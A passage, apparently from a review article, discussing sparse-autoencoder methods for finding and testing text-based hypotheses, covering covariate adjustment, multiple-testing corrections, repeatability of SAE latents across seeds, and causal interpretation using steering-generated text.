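$$\tilde z_{ij} = z_{ij} - \bar z_j^{(g_i)}, \qquad \tilde y_i = y_i - \bar y^{(g_i)},$$

where $g_i$ is the subgroup of text $i$. They then run the lasso on these new values, with a weight for each text that is inversely proportional to the size of its subgroup. With squared error, it minimises

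$$\sum_i w_i \Big(\tilde y_i - \sum_j \tilde z_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|, \qquad w_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{g_i}}.$$

Subtracting the averages removes differences between subgroups. Suppose that Republicans gave 160 of 200 procedural speeches but only 340 of 800 other speeches. A latent for Senate schedules is active in half of each party's procedural speeches and in no others. Its overall separation score is 0.33, because 80% of the speeches that activate it are Republican, compared with 47% of the rest. Among procedural speeches alone, 80% are Republican whether or not the latent is active, so the latent no longer predicts party after the subtraction.

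The weights give each subgroup the same total influence, so a difference found only in a small subgroup can count as much as differences in larger ones. However, weighting also adds noise. By a standard formula for weighted samples, 2,000 texts split into subgroups of 1,900 and 100 give about the same precision as 380 equally weighted texts. Very small subgroups are worse still, because a text that is alone in its subgroup becomes zero after the subtraction and contributes nothing.

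This method assumes that an effect has the same direction in every subgroup. In the example with the two majorities, the effects would cancel, and with equal weights they would cancel even if one majority supplied 95% of the speeches. Xu and colleagues treat this as a failure, but whether it is one depends on the question. Someone looking for lasting differences between the parties would want the analysis to drop the phrase, as ExperiGen's did.

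The method also fails if the covariate determines the outcome. If a researcher grouped the speeches from 2005–07 by whether the speaker belonged to the majority, each subgroup would contain only one party, so every $\tilde y_i$ would be zero and there would be nothing to predict.

HypotheSAEs already does something similar for headlines, since taking the difference between two paired headlines is equivalent to removing the average of a subgroup of two. Topic and period therefore can't explain why one headline wins. It makes no such adjustment for reviews, so a complaint could predict low ratings partly because it is common at a type of restaurant that people rate poorly for other reasons.

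### Tests with known differences

To test both remedies, Xu and colleagues built two groups of bill summaries, A and B, with known differences, as they did to compare the lasso with the separation score. They repeated each test ten times with different randomly chosen topics.

The rare-subgroup test used three topics from social policy and three from government and the economy. Within each topic, one subtopic went to A and another to B. For health, A might get bills on mental health while B got bills on the drug industry. Only the three social-policy differences counted as correct answers. The methods received covariates that identified which summaries belonged to each social-policy topic, but not which subtopics distinguished A from B.

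In the hardest version, social policy made up 20% of group A and 80% of group B. The reversal test used ten subtopics. For bills from before 2011, five subtopics were in group A and the other five in group B, and for later bills they were swapped. The two periods were the same size, so no subtopic was linked to either group overall.

The table gives the average F1 between the labels and the true subtopics. The headings of the first three columns give the share of social policy in group A.

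| Method | 50% | 35% | 20% | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages removed, subgroups weighted | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Averages removed, no weights | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Interaction-lasso | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Plain lasso | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Prompting with covariates | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Prompting without covariates | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
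| Random examples | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Examples of the right answer | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Each remedy works on the problem it was designed for and fails on the other. Under reversal, interaction-lasso did better than plain lasso in all ten runs, which gives a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with this test and ten runs.

The last two rows are reference points for the other scores. For "random examples", a language model named a difference between two arbitrary halves of a set of 20 summaries. This scores well above zero because the label may happen to name a relevant topic. Plain lasso does no better than this in the 35%, 20% and reversal tests, so in those tests it found essentially nothing it was meant to find.

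For "examples of the right answer", the model received summaries from the two sides of each true difference. Its F1 was still only about 0.7 to 0.8, so much of the remaining gap comes from turning examples into accurate labels. On the scale for similar wording, the weighted method scored 0.73 in the 20% test, about the same as the model given the right examples. The weighted method's labels name the right subjects but fit the individual summaries less well.

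The test strongly favours methods that receive covariates. Groups A and B differed in six subtopics, but each method could return only three hypotheses and only social policy counted, so a global method got no credit for correctly describing a difference in defence policy. Broad topics also helped plain lasso predict the group. In the 20% version, a bill about health is four times as likely to be in B as in A, so "is about health" is a true and useful description of B, but it isn't the target answer.

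The weights add to this advantage. Social policy makes up half of all the summaries in every version of the test, so it is rare only within group A. The covariates split it into three subgroups and leave everything else in a fourth, so weighting the subgroups equally gives social policy three quarters of the total weight. This probably explains why the weighted method beats plain lasso even at 50%, where removing the averages alone makes almost no difference.

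A researcher interested only in social policy could also run the plain lasso on just the social policy bills. Xu and colleagues didn't test this simpler option, so their results don't show how much of the gain requires the new method. They also chose the size of the SAE by how closely the resulting labels matched the known answers on tuning texts, which would be impossible with real data.

### Whether prompting can do the same

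The two prompting methods test whether a language model can account for covariates by reading examples. In both, GPT-4.1 read 100 summaries from each group in a single prompt and directly proposed differences between the groups. In one, the prompt also included each summary's covariate values and instructions to find patterns that were strong either overall or within a subgroup.

Xu and colleagues then varied the number of summaries per group (25, 50 or 100) and repeated the tests with GPT-5.4, a stronger model from March 2026. Neither more summaries nor the stronger model consistently improved the results, and neither did adding covariate values to the prompt.

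In the 20% test, four fifths of group A was about government and the economy, so a model asked how A differs from B would naturally name those topics. The scores of 0.08 and 0.09, far below those for random examples, therefore don't mean that the model misread the summaries. This explanation fits the version without covariates, which wasn't told that only social policy counted. It is weaker for the version with covariates, although the instructions for that version also allowed overall differences.

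The results are good evidence that including covariate labels in one long prompt doesn't replace a regression. They are weaker evidence about agents such as ExperiGen, which can run a regression themselves, because Xu and colleagues didn't test such an agent.

### Speeches and classrooms

Real data have no list of right answers, so Xu and colleagues asked researchers to rate the hypotheses. They compared plain lasso with the weighted method on two datasets, with ten hypotheses from each method. They left out interaction-lasso because they consider reversals rare in practice, citing a handbook on reviewing medical trials. Reversals may be more common in politics, where parties swap roles after elections.

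The first dataset was the same set of speeches from 2005–07. A language model judged whether each speech contained substantive discussion of policy or only procedure, and this judgement served as the covariate. Eight of the ten hypotheses were much the same for both methods. Each method also had two of its own:

- Plain lasso found talk of progress towards democracy in Iraq, and criticism of unfair procedure or a lack of accountability in government.
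- The weighted method found talk of border security, and statistics showing that the economy is strong.

The covariate did not remove the procedural hypotheses. Both lists still include requests for unanimous consent, Senate committee meetings and the scheduling of votes. Removing the averages corrects for one party giving more procedural speeches than the other. But the majority may still make more of the requests within procedural speeches, and any such difference would remain. If procedural speeches are the smaller subgroup, the weights also increase the influence of those speeches.

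The weighted method's two new hypotheses also resemble earlier results. When Movva and colleagues selected 20 hypotheses with plain lasso, the significant ones included illegal immigration and economic growth. The covariate may have moved these subjects up the ranking, but a longer list from the plain method would probably have included them.

The second dataset contains transcripts of elementary maths lessons, recorded in the United States between 2010 and 2013 and cut into segments of about seven and a half minutes. Trained observers had scored how well the teacher dealt with students' errors and difficulties. Xu and colleagues used about 10,000 segments, half with low scores and half with middle or high ones. Their covariate was the observers' score for the teacher's behaviour management, because teachers who spend much of the lesson keeping order have less time to address mistakes in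 maths. About 30% of segments were in the subgroup with weaker behaviour management.

Here the two methods shared seven hypotheses, most of them about teachers asking students to explain their reasoning. These were the other three from each:

| Plain lasso | Weighted method |
|---|---|
| Gives students practical tasks, such as handing out papers | Has students work in small groups and explain concepts to one another |
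| Has students write about what they learned | Checks in with individual students about their understanding |
| Uses whole-class commands to keep order | Discusses units of weight at length |

Two of plain lasso's three hypotheses are about running the classroom, which the covariate was meant to account for, while two of the weighted method's three describe ways of teaching. Individual follow-up looks especially promising, because it was 20.6 percentage points more common in the better-rated segments. The hypothesis about units of weight is harder to defend, because they were 0.6 points less common in those segments, and the difference may only reflect which lessons observers happened to visit.

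Two researchers who knew the field rated each dataset's hypotheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which method produced them. They first rated how much each hypothesis helped them understand the difference between the groups while accounting for the covariate. They then saw the figures for each subgroup and rated whether this breakdown added anything. The table covers only the hypotheses that one method found and the other didn't.

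| | Plain lasso | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches: helpfulness | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Classrooms: helpfulness | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Both: helpfulness | 2.50 | 3.10 |
| Speeches: value of the breakdown | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Classrooms: value of the breakdown | 2.33 | 3.50 |

The weighted method scored higher than plain lasso for helpfulness on both datasets, but each method's overall average comes from ten ratings of five hypotheses. The ratings total 31 for the weighted method and 25 for plain lasso, so the difference could disappear if raters changed their minds about two or three hypotheses. A score of 3 means "somewhat helpful", so on average the raters found neither set very helpful. The ratings also leave out the 15 hypotheses that both methods produced, so the covariates changed only a quarter of the results.

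The breakdown by subgroup was useful for classrooms but not for speeches. One rater of the speeches noted that the breakdown mostly confirmed what the wording of the hypotheses already made clear. For example, a hypothesis about border security is obviously about policy, so learning that the subject appears mainly in policy speeches adds nothing.

### Covariates that nobody specified

Both remedies depend on someone naming the right covariates. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't discover which covariates matter or correct for those left out. In the speeches, controlling for policy and procedure wouldn't correct for the uneven distribution of public land across states. A researcher would also have to think to include the speaker's state. Each added covariate divides the texts into smaller subgroups.

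The covariate also has to be measured well. People assigned the bills' topics, but a language model was used to classify which speeches were about policy, and its mistakes would put speeches in the wrong subgroup. Attributes measured on a scale, such as a speaker's years in office, have to be grouped into categories first or adjusted for in a different way.

Controlling for every available covariate is also risky, because some covariates are part of what the researcher wants to study. Parties differ in which subjects they raise as well as in what they say about them. If the researcher grouped speeches by subject and subtracted each group's average, they would miss that Republicans talk more about illegal immigration, which is a real difference in priorities.

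ExperiGen partly addresses this problem, since its agent suggested the session of Congress as a covariate without a researcher pointing to it. In that comparison, Sengupta and colleagues also gave HypotheSAEs the session and the majority party for each speech, but none of its steps checks whether a pattern holds across sessions. An agent could propose covariates and pass them to one of the new selection rules, though it would be limited to attributes that someone had recorded or that a model could infer from the text.

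## Multiple testing and repeatability

The procedural speeches show that a real pattern can mislead. Other patterns arise by chance, and a search through thousands of latents will turn up many of them. Carlson's *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* gives an example with 10,000 concepts, of which only 100 differ between two groups of texts. At the usual 5% significance level, about 495 of the other 9,900 will pass the test by chance, so even if all 100 real differences also pass, 83% of the discoveries are false.

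HypotheSAEs tests only its 20 selected labels, on held-out texts, so the Bonferroni correction covers 20 tests instead of 4,096. Testing all 4,096 latents from the speeches would require a p-value below 0.000012, about 200 times stricter than the threshold for 20 tests.

This protection lasts only as long as the held-out texts stay out of the search. Suppose a researcher looks at the final results, changes the size of the SAE and runs everything again. After five rounds, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 25%, and readers who see only the best-looking list can't tell how many rounds were run.

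The test also assumes that the held-out texts are independent, which is doubtful for the speeches. Each member of Congress gives many speeches, so a member's habits may appear in both the training and the held-out texts. With about 540 members, the 12,000 held-out speeches average about 22 per member. If two speeches by the same member have a correlation of just 0.05 in whether a label fits, the 12,000 speeches carry about as much information on party as 5,900 independent ones. A regression that doesn't account for this correlation gives p-values that are too small.

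### How sample size affects significance

The final tests used 4,400 pairs of headlines but 12,000 speeches, and this difference alone changes what counts as significant. If the outcome is a coin flip and a label fits a share $q$ of $n$ texts, the standard error of its separation score is about

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n\,q\,(1-q)}}.$$

A score must be about 3.02 standard errors from zero to pass the corrected threshold for 20 hypotheses. The table gives the smallest separation score that passes.

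| Share of texts that fit the label | 4,400 texts | 12,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.076 | 0.046 |
| 50% | 0.046 | 0.028 |

Take a label that fits 10% of texts and has a true separation score of 0.06. It would pass about 26% of the time with 4,400 texts and 82% of the time with 12,000. HypotheSAEs had 15 significant hypotheses on each of its three datasets, but those on speeches could be weaker than those on headlines and still pass. (The figures are only a rough guide to the real tests, which use pairs for headlines and fit all 20 labels together.)

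Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With 4,400 texts, this label reaches significance only if its estimated score is above 0.076, so every significant estimate is at least 25% too high. The significant estimates would average about 0.09, which is 50% above the true score. The weakest significant headline hypotheses would therefore probably look weaker in a new sample.

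### Errors in the annotations

The final test relies on a language model to decide which texts fit each label, and the model's mistakes can hide real predictors. Suppose a label fits 10% of texts and has a separation score of 0.10. If the model correctly applies the label to 80% of these texts and wrongly applies it to 5% of the others, the measured score falls to about 0.06. With 4,400 texts, the chance that the label passes the test drops from 83% to 38%.

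Those errors are unrelated to the outcome, so they can't make a useless label look predictive, but errors that depend on the outcome can. Suppose a label fits 10% of speeches from each party. Among the speeches it doesn't fit, the annotator wrongly applies it to 5% of Republican ones and 2% of Democratic ones, perhaps because the subject sounds Republican. The label then gets a separation score of about 0.06, although its true score is zero. It would pass 35% of the time with 4,400 speeches and 91% of the time with 12,000, so a larger sample makes this problem worse.

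Neither a held-out set nor a stricter threshold reveals such a bias, because the annotator makes the same mistakes on new texts. A researcher could look for it by having people annotate a sample and comparing the annotator's error rates across values of the outcome. The tests by Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that GPT models rarely infer attributes in this way, but a general test could miss a bias of three percentage points.

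### Testing thousands of concepts at once

Setting texts aside is costly when there are few of them, and an experiment with open-ended survey answers may have only 800 participants. Carlson, who first circulated his framework in October 2025 and revised it in November 2026, doesn't narrow the list of concepts before testing. He tests them all and corrects for their number:

1. A language model with an existing SAE reads each text. A concept counts as present if its latent is active on any token, and latents with identical existing labels count as one concept.
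2. For each concept, the researcher defines a difference to test, such as how much more often it appears in the treatment group than in the control group.
3. One procedure tests all the differences together.
4. A language model labels the concepts that pass, using the ten texts that activate each one most strongly. Another model checks the labels on 10 to 20% of the texts, which play no part in the other steps.

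The SAE was trained on other data, so the texts in the study don't affect the list of concepts. In the experiments, the text is a response to the treatment, and the treatment group takes the place of the outcome.

The procedure guarantees that, in large samples,

$$\Pr(\text{at least } k \text{ false discoveries}) \le \alpha.$$

With $k = 1$, this is the guarantee that the Bonferroni correction gives. Carlson mostly uses $k = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, which allows up to four false discoveries in order to find more real ones.

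The cutoff comes from a simulation. For each text, the computer draws one random number and multiplies the text's deviation from the average on every concept by it. Summing the results over all texts gives one test statistic per concept, as the statistics might look if no concept had a real effect, with the correlations between concepts intact. The computer repeats this many times, records the fifth-largest statistic each time, and sets the cutoff at the value that the fifth-largest exceeds only 5% of the time. If at least five concepts pass, further rounds can use that information to lower the cutoff for the rest.

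Statisticians already had this procedure for small numbers of tests. Carlson proved that it also works when the concepts far outnumber the texts, provided $k$ stays small. He then tested it by randomly assigning fake treatments to real survey answers, so any discovery was false. In 2,000 simulated datasets for each sample size, the error rate exceeded its limit only with 150 texts and $k = 1$.

### What the framework found

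Carlson reanalysed texts from four published economics studies, one of which supplied two experiments.

| Texts | Number of texts | Concepts | Discoveries, $k = 5$ | Discoveries, $k = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of inflation, after reading an expert's account | 758 | 5,420 | 162 | 106 |
| Explanations of inflation, after reading a news article | 673 | 5,548 | 17 | 3 |
| Guesses at why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 15 | 5 |
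| Work emails written with or without access to ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 128 | 46 |
| Survey answers on the causes of high inflation | 428 | 1,173 | 186 | – |

A plain Bonferroni correction would have given 97 discoveries in the first experiment and 3 in the second. Most of the gain therefore comes from allowing a few errors, and the simulated cutoff adds little by itself.

In the first experiment, some participants read that pent-up demand from the pandemic had caused inflation. The original researchers coded the answers by hand for 16 explanations and found that this one became 37.8 percentage points more common. Carlson found nearly the same increase for a concept covering words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending". The original researchers also found that mentions of an energy crisis fell by 7.9 points. None of Carlson's concepts about energy became rarer, but several about the war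 in Ukraine and international actors did, which suggests a broader shift away from foreign causes. He also found more talk of greed and of President Biden taking office, two effects the original researchers had missed.

The survey had no treatment, so Carlson estimated how common each concept was in the answers. Over a third expressed uncertainty about what causes inflation, which the original keyword analysis had not counted. In the emails, he found that ChatGPT increased reassuring and collaborative language and phrases like "I hope this email finds you well", and reduced exclamation marks. These are some of the clearest cases of SAE methods finding patterns that earlier researchers had missed in the same texts.

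There are fewer distinct findings than discoveries, because many of the concepts overlap. The guarantee is also much weaker for short lists, since four false discoveries would be 2.5% of 162 but 27% of 15. Carlson offers a second guarantee that directly limits the share of discoveries that are false. With a limit of 10%, the first experiment could gain 13 more discoveries. The experiments with 17 and 15 discoveries would return none, because with $k = 5$ a list needs at least 40 discoveries to qualify.

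A more serious limitation is that Carlson's framework tests the latents and not their labels, so a wrong label can be reported as a discovery because its latent really does differ. He scores each label by how accurately it predicts whether the latent is active, and treats a score above 0.75 as good. But if a latent is active in 5% of texts, a label that fits no text is 95% accurate. He also defines precision and recall, which would reveal such a label, but doesn't report them for these studies. Researchers could fix this by annotating a fresh set of texts with the labels and testing the annotations, as HypotheSAEs does when it tests whether texts that fit a label have a different outcome.

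The framework still leaves researchers some choices, though fewer than hand coding does. Carlson did not preregister these analyses, and for the survey he dropped the more common half of the concepts. He recommends fixing $k$ in advance, or fixing a short list of values and reporting the value at which each discovery first appears.

Researchers who keep adding texts until a result becomes significant will normally get too many false positives. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* describes a test that remains valid whenever the researcher stops. It limits the expected share of discoveries that are false, regardless of how the latents depend on one another. The test checks whether switching off a latent changes what a language model does, so it would need adapting before it could test predictors of clicks or votes.

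### Detecting AI-written text and other applications

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Dugan and colleagues used SAE latents to predict whether a person or an AI wrote a text. They took existing SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B, trained them further on texts of the relevant kind, and discarded latents whose labels scored below 0.7. They then fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to the remaining latents. The table gives its AUC on texts like the training data and on a test set from different sources.

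| Detector | Similar texts | Different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with good labels | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned as a detector | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Counts of grammar, punctuation and other style features | 0.82 | 0.78 |

This contrasts with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes often did worse than other probes on unfamiliar texts. But the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary linear probe on the same activations, so the advantage may come from leaving the language model unchanged and have little to do with the SAE.

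The labels also revealed some very specific predictors. In a set of peer reviews, double colons after bold headings appeared in 11 reviews by people and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. Human reviewers were much more likely to write "seem" or "seems". Chance can't explain differences this large, but how someone prompted the models or collected the reviews might. Dugan and colleagues suspect a flaw of this kind because every detector they trained on the reviews was nearly perfect.

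They also checked some labels by turning them into exact search patterns. About half matched their latents almost perfectly, while the others were too broad to varying degrees. If a latent responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and the data contain "Tom" only in that position, the label will probably just be "Tom" and still get a perfect score.

Other groups have used latents to compare language models. Jiang and colleagues found that Grok-4 asks users for more context 45.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one model outperforms another. Its SAE receives each word's embedding and the probabilities that the models gave the word, so the outcome helps shape the latents. That should make small differences in performance easier to find, but the same texts then can't provide an independent test.

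Carlson cites social science work by Wang, Saperstein and Pierson on finding themes in free-text survey answers. Pierson also co-created HypotheSAEs, so this use of the approach is not fully independent.

### Would a retrained SAE find the same latents?

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which a setting called the seed determines. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs so that the paired latents were as similar as possible. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

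SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their latents when they had about 32,000 latents on the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% when they had about 131,000 on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run misses some understandable concepts.

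Paulo and Belrose explain that the training objective has many local optima, and the seed determines which one the SAE reaches. Larger SAEs and larger $k$ (here the number of active latents) reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. Top-k SAEs, the type that HypotheSAEs uses, were less repeatable than an older type that penalises total activation.

Three of the creators of HypotheSAEs have since reported more encouraging results for text embeddings. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every embedding is a sum of a few basic features from a large fixed set. They prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE too small to learn the whole set will still learn the most common features, and that a larger SAE will keep these and add rarer ones.

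To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, using embeddings from two models. About 70% of the latents in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. When SAEs were trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of their latents matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components. In SAEs with roughly 16,000 to 66,000 latents, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones.

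Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the SAEs with a different seed. Comparing their figures with the earlier results suggests that size matters a great deal.

| What the SAE reconstructs | Latents | Share matched under another seed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 92% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54% |
| Activations of Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
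| Activations of Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% |

The two teams' results conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. At 32,768 latents, the results differ by only 12 points, and part of that gap may come from the matching rule, because Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions.

HypotheSAEs used between 32 and 4,096 latents, which is in the more repeatable range. But it trained its SAE for speeches on 114,000 chunks of text, a tiny fraction of 90 million, and Paulo and Belrose found that less training makes latents less repeatable. Rare concepts are the most likely to change between runs, and some of the most useful hypotheses, such as the one about food poisoning, are about rare concepts.

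A broad latent that splits into narrower ones as an SAE grows can return when the SAE grows further. In an example from Peng and colleagues, a small SAE has one latent for pets, a medium-sized one has separate latents for cats and dogs, and a large one has all three. They saw this in real SAEs for words beginning with "a", where the general latent faded at medium sizes and returned at large ones. It no longer faded when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents per text, so a researcher who gets only narrow hypotheses might first try raising $k$, the number of latents used per text.

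### Changes in the text

A latent can also switch off when someone adds detail to a text. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, for example changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for the noun should stay active while new ones become active too. The paper found that the set of active latents changed substantially more than the meaning did for a person.

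Bolik and colleagues note that top-k SAEs can't pass this test, because a new latent can become active only if another becomes inactive. In HypotheSAEs, a headline about a surprising rescue might activate the surprise latent, while a longer version that also mentions a dog, a video and a politician might not. This adds noise to the lasso's selection of latents but not to the final test, which uses only the labels.

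### Would the final hypotheses be the same?

The seed affects which real predictors a run finds, but not whether a given label predicts the outcome on held-out texts.

The share of matching latents also doesn't determine how similar two final lists would be. If 87% of latents have a match, about 17 of 20 selected latents should have a counterpart in a second SAE. The lists could differ more than this if the lasso selects a correlated latent instead of the counterpart, or less if latents that don't match receive nearly the same label.

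None of these stability studies compares the final lists of hypotheses across seeds. The closest evidence comes from other teams that ran the method on the same speeches. Xu and colleagues again found the three procedural hypotheses, and Sengupta and colleagues found the one about unanimous consent. Strong predictors therefore seem to recur even when another team runs the method. But these three are among the strongest signs of a Republican speaker, so they are little evidence of whether weaker hypotheses would recur.

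A researcher could test repeatability directly by training ten SAEs with different seeds, annotating the same held-out speeches with all ten lists of hypotheses, and counting how many hypotheses in each list have a close match in the others. At the early 2025 prices that Movva and colleagues paid, this would cost about $230, nearly all of it for annotation.

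## From predictor to cause

A hypothesis can predict clicks in every new sample and still be bad advice. Suppose surprise has no effect on clicks, but headlines that withhold the end of the story win 60% of the time and those that don't win 45%. If 80% of headlines about surprise withhold the ending, compared with 30% of other headlines, the headlines about surprise will win 57% of the time and the others 49.5%. Surprise will also predict clicks on held-out headlines, because the same writers wrote them. But an editor who adds surprise to a headline and changes nothing else will gain no clicks.

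Including the second feature in a regression would solve the problem, but only if a label described that feature. HypotheSAEs controls for the other 19 labels when it tests each one, but a headline has far more than 20 features.

### One headline, many features

The Upworthy data come closer to showing causes than the reviews or speeches do, because each reader saw a randomly chosen version. Gligorić and colleagues point out that comparing headlines for the same article also holds its author, content and context fixed.

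However, Upworthy's software randomly assigned whole headlines, not surprise alone. The writer who decided to use surprise also chose all the other words in the headline.

*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) says that a causal reading requires the extra assumption that any unmeasured features that affect readers are unrelated to the measured ones. *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks* (2024) lists this among five conditions from earlier work by Fong and Grimmer. The other four are that texts are randomly assigned to readers, that each reader's exposure depends only on their own text, that every combination of features has some chance of appearing, and that no feature is perfectly predictable from the others. Upworthy's design satisfies the random assignment condition. The assumption about unmeasured features is doubtful, because the writers tried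 to make every headline as strong as possible and probably combined features they thought worked well together.

Matias and colleagues explain that Upworthy tested "packages" of a headline and a picture, and that writers rarely tried every combination. If a surprising headline came with a more striking picture, the picture may have caused the extra clicks. This probably matters little on average, since Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical results for negative words after removing the experiments in which the picture varied.

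Even comparing whole headlines is unsafe for the experiments with suspect randomisation, which Movva and colleagues left out. In *Author Correction*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) suspect that a web cache served only one version at a time between June 2013 and January 2014, in which case readers who saw different versions may have arrived at different times and from different places. The Upworthy Research Archive's *about the archive* page reports that the fault didn't materially affect the findings of six published studies.

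### Best against worst

Comparing only the most and least clicked headlines of each experiment, as Movva and colleagues do, makes differences look larger than they are. Each version in the archive had about 3,570 readers on average, 1.52% of whom clicked. With that many readers each, four identical headlines would still have click rates about 0.42 percentage points apart between best and worst, more than a quarter of the average click rate.

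HypotheSAEs ignores the size of the gap, but the selection inflates the chance of winning too. Suppose that the observed click rates in an experiment follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a feature raises the click rate by a small amount $\delta$. If one headline in a pair has the feature and the other doesn't, the one with it wins with a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m_n}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sigma},$$

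where $n$ is the number of headlines from which the best and worst come, and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. For a random pair, $n$ is 2 and $m_n$ is 0.56. For the best and worst of four, $m_n$ is 1.03. With $\delta$ at 0.1 points and $\sigma$ at 0.3, the headline with the feature wins about 59% of random pairs but 67% of best-worst pairs.

The separation scores for headlines therefore probably overestimate the effect of an ordinary rewrite, perhaps by a factor of nearly two. The selection shouldn't create an effect where there is none, since a feature unrelated to clicks is as likely to appear in the worst headline as in the best.

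*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) avoids the problem by taking the two headlines with the most readers from each experiment, whatever their click rates. In 417 experiments, exactly one of the two was a question. On average, the question's click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower (standard error 0.024), or about 8% lower relative to a rate of 1.52%.

HypotheSAEs reports a separation score of −0.12 for questions, which looks similar but refers to the chance of winning, not the click rate. In both results, questions are associated with fewer clicks. Neither result isolates the effect of the question form, since writers may also use questions for vaguer headlines or duller points.

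### Producing texts that differ in one feature

A researcher can try to separate the features by writing new texts in which only one of them changes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE latents both to find the feature and to write the texts. Its main example is a set of public comments from California city council meetings, scored for civility. It also uses political advertisements, where the outcome is the politician's party, and Reddit comments that either discriminate against an out-group or support it.

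The SAEs are existing ones for the token activations of three language models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B). Feldman and colleagues choose latents in four steps:

1. They drop latents whose descriptions concern punctuation, code and the like, latents that are active in more than 1% of the training data or more than 70% of the texts being studied, and latents that never vary.
2. They put the remaining activations on a common scale and keep the 16 to 256 latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes, such as civil and uncivil comments.
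3. They fit a logistic regression with a lasso penalty several times and rank each latent by its median position across the fits. This favours latents that are consistently important, which helps with the lasso's habit of shifting weight between correlated predictors.
4. They read the descriptions of the top latents on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, and pick three per layer by hand.

They then steer the language model with each latent as it writes. If $a$ is the model's activation at a token and $d$ the latent's direction, they replace $a$ with

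$$a' = a + \alpha \lVert a \rVert d,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model writes a reply to an existing text, for example as another council member. For each latent, Feldman and colleagues took 300 texts and generated 25 replies to each, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1.2. With 81 latents, this came to 607,500 replies.

One example steers a latent for insults in replies to a comment in favour of banning leaf blowers. At $\alpha = 0$, the reply thanks the speaker and supports the ban. At 0.2 it is still polite but opposes the ban. At 0.5 it accuses the speaker of "failed attempts at relevance". The steering changed the reply's position as well as its tone, so if readers rated the last reply as less civil than the first, they might be reacting to the insults, the disagreement or both.

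To measure how strongly a reply expresses the feature, Feldman and colleagues average the cosine similarity between the reply's token activations and the latent's direction. They score each latent on how steadily this measure rises with $\alpha$, have another language model grade the replies for coherence from 0 to 3, and multiply the two scores. Latents from the middle layers scored highest. For Gemma, the combined score averaged 4.20 in layer 20, compared with 1.16 in layer 9 and 2.25 in layer 31.

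### Estimating the effect

For each latent, they compare the fifth of replies that express the feature most strongly with the fifth that express it least. They keep only source texts with replies in both groups, so differences between source texts can't explain the result. But the replies still differ in other ways, such as whether they support the ban.

Adding a reply's embedding to the regression doesn't work as a control for everything else in the reply, because the embedding also contains the feature itself. In the experiments, embeddings predicted almost perfectly which group a reply belonged to. The regression then has no similar replies from the two groups to compare. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap.

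*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much overlap can remain. If the best possible classifier makes errors at a rate $R$, then at most a share $R/\alpha$ of texts can have a probability between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ of belonging to the first group, where $\alpha$ is a chosen margin, not the steering strength. With an error rate of 1%, at most 10% of texts have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A better embedding lowers $R$, so even less overlap can remain.

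Feldman and colleagues' main solution is to predict each number in the embedding from the group and subtract the prediction. Because there are only two groups, this amounts to subtracting each group's average from its members' embeddings. A simpler version drops the embedding's first principal component, which tends to contain most of the information about the group.

The bias that remains after the adjustment is provably at most $2L\delta$, where $\delta$ is how much the replies' other features still differ between the groups and $L$ is how strongly the outcome can respond to those features. If $\delta$ were 0.1 and $L$ were 3, the estimate could be off by at most 0.6. In a study with real readers, a researcher would not know $\delta$ or $L$.

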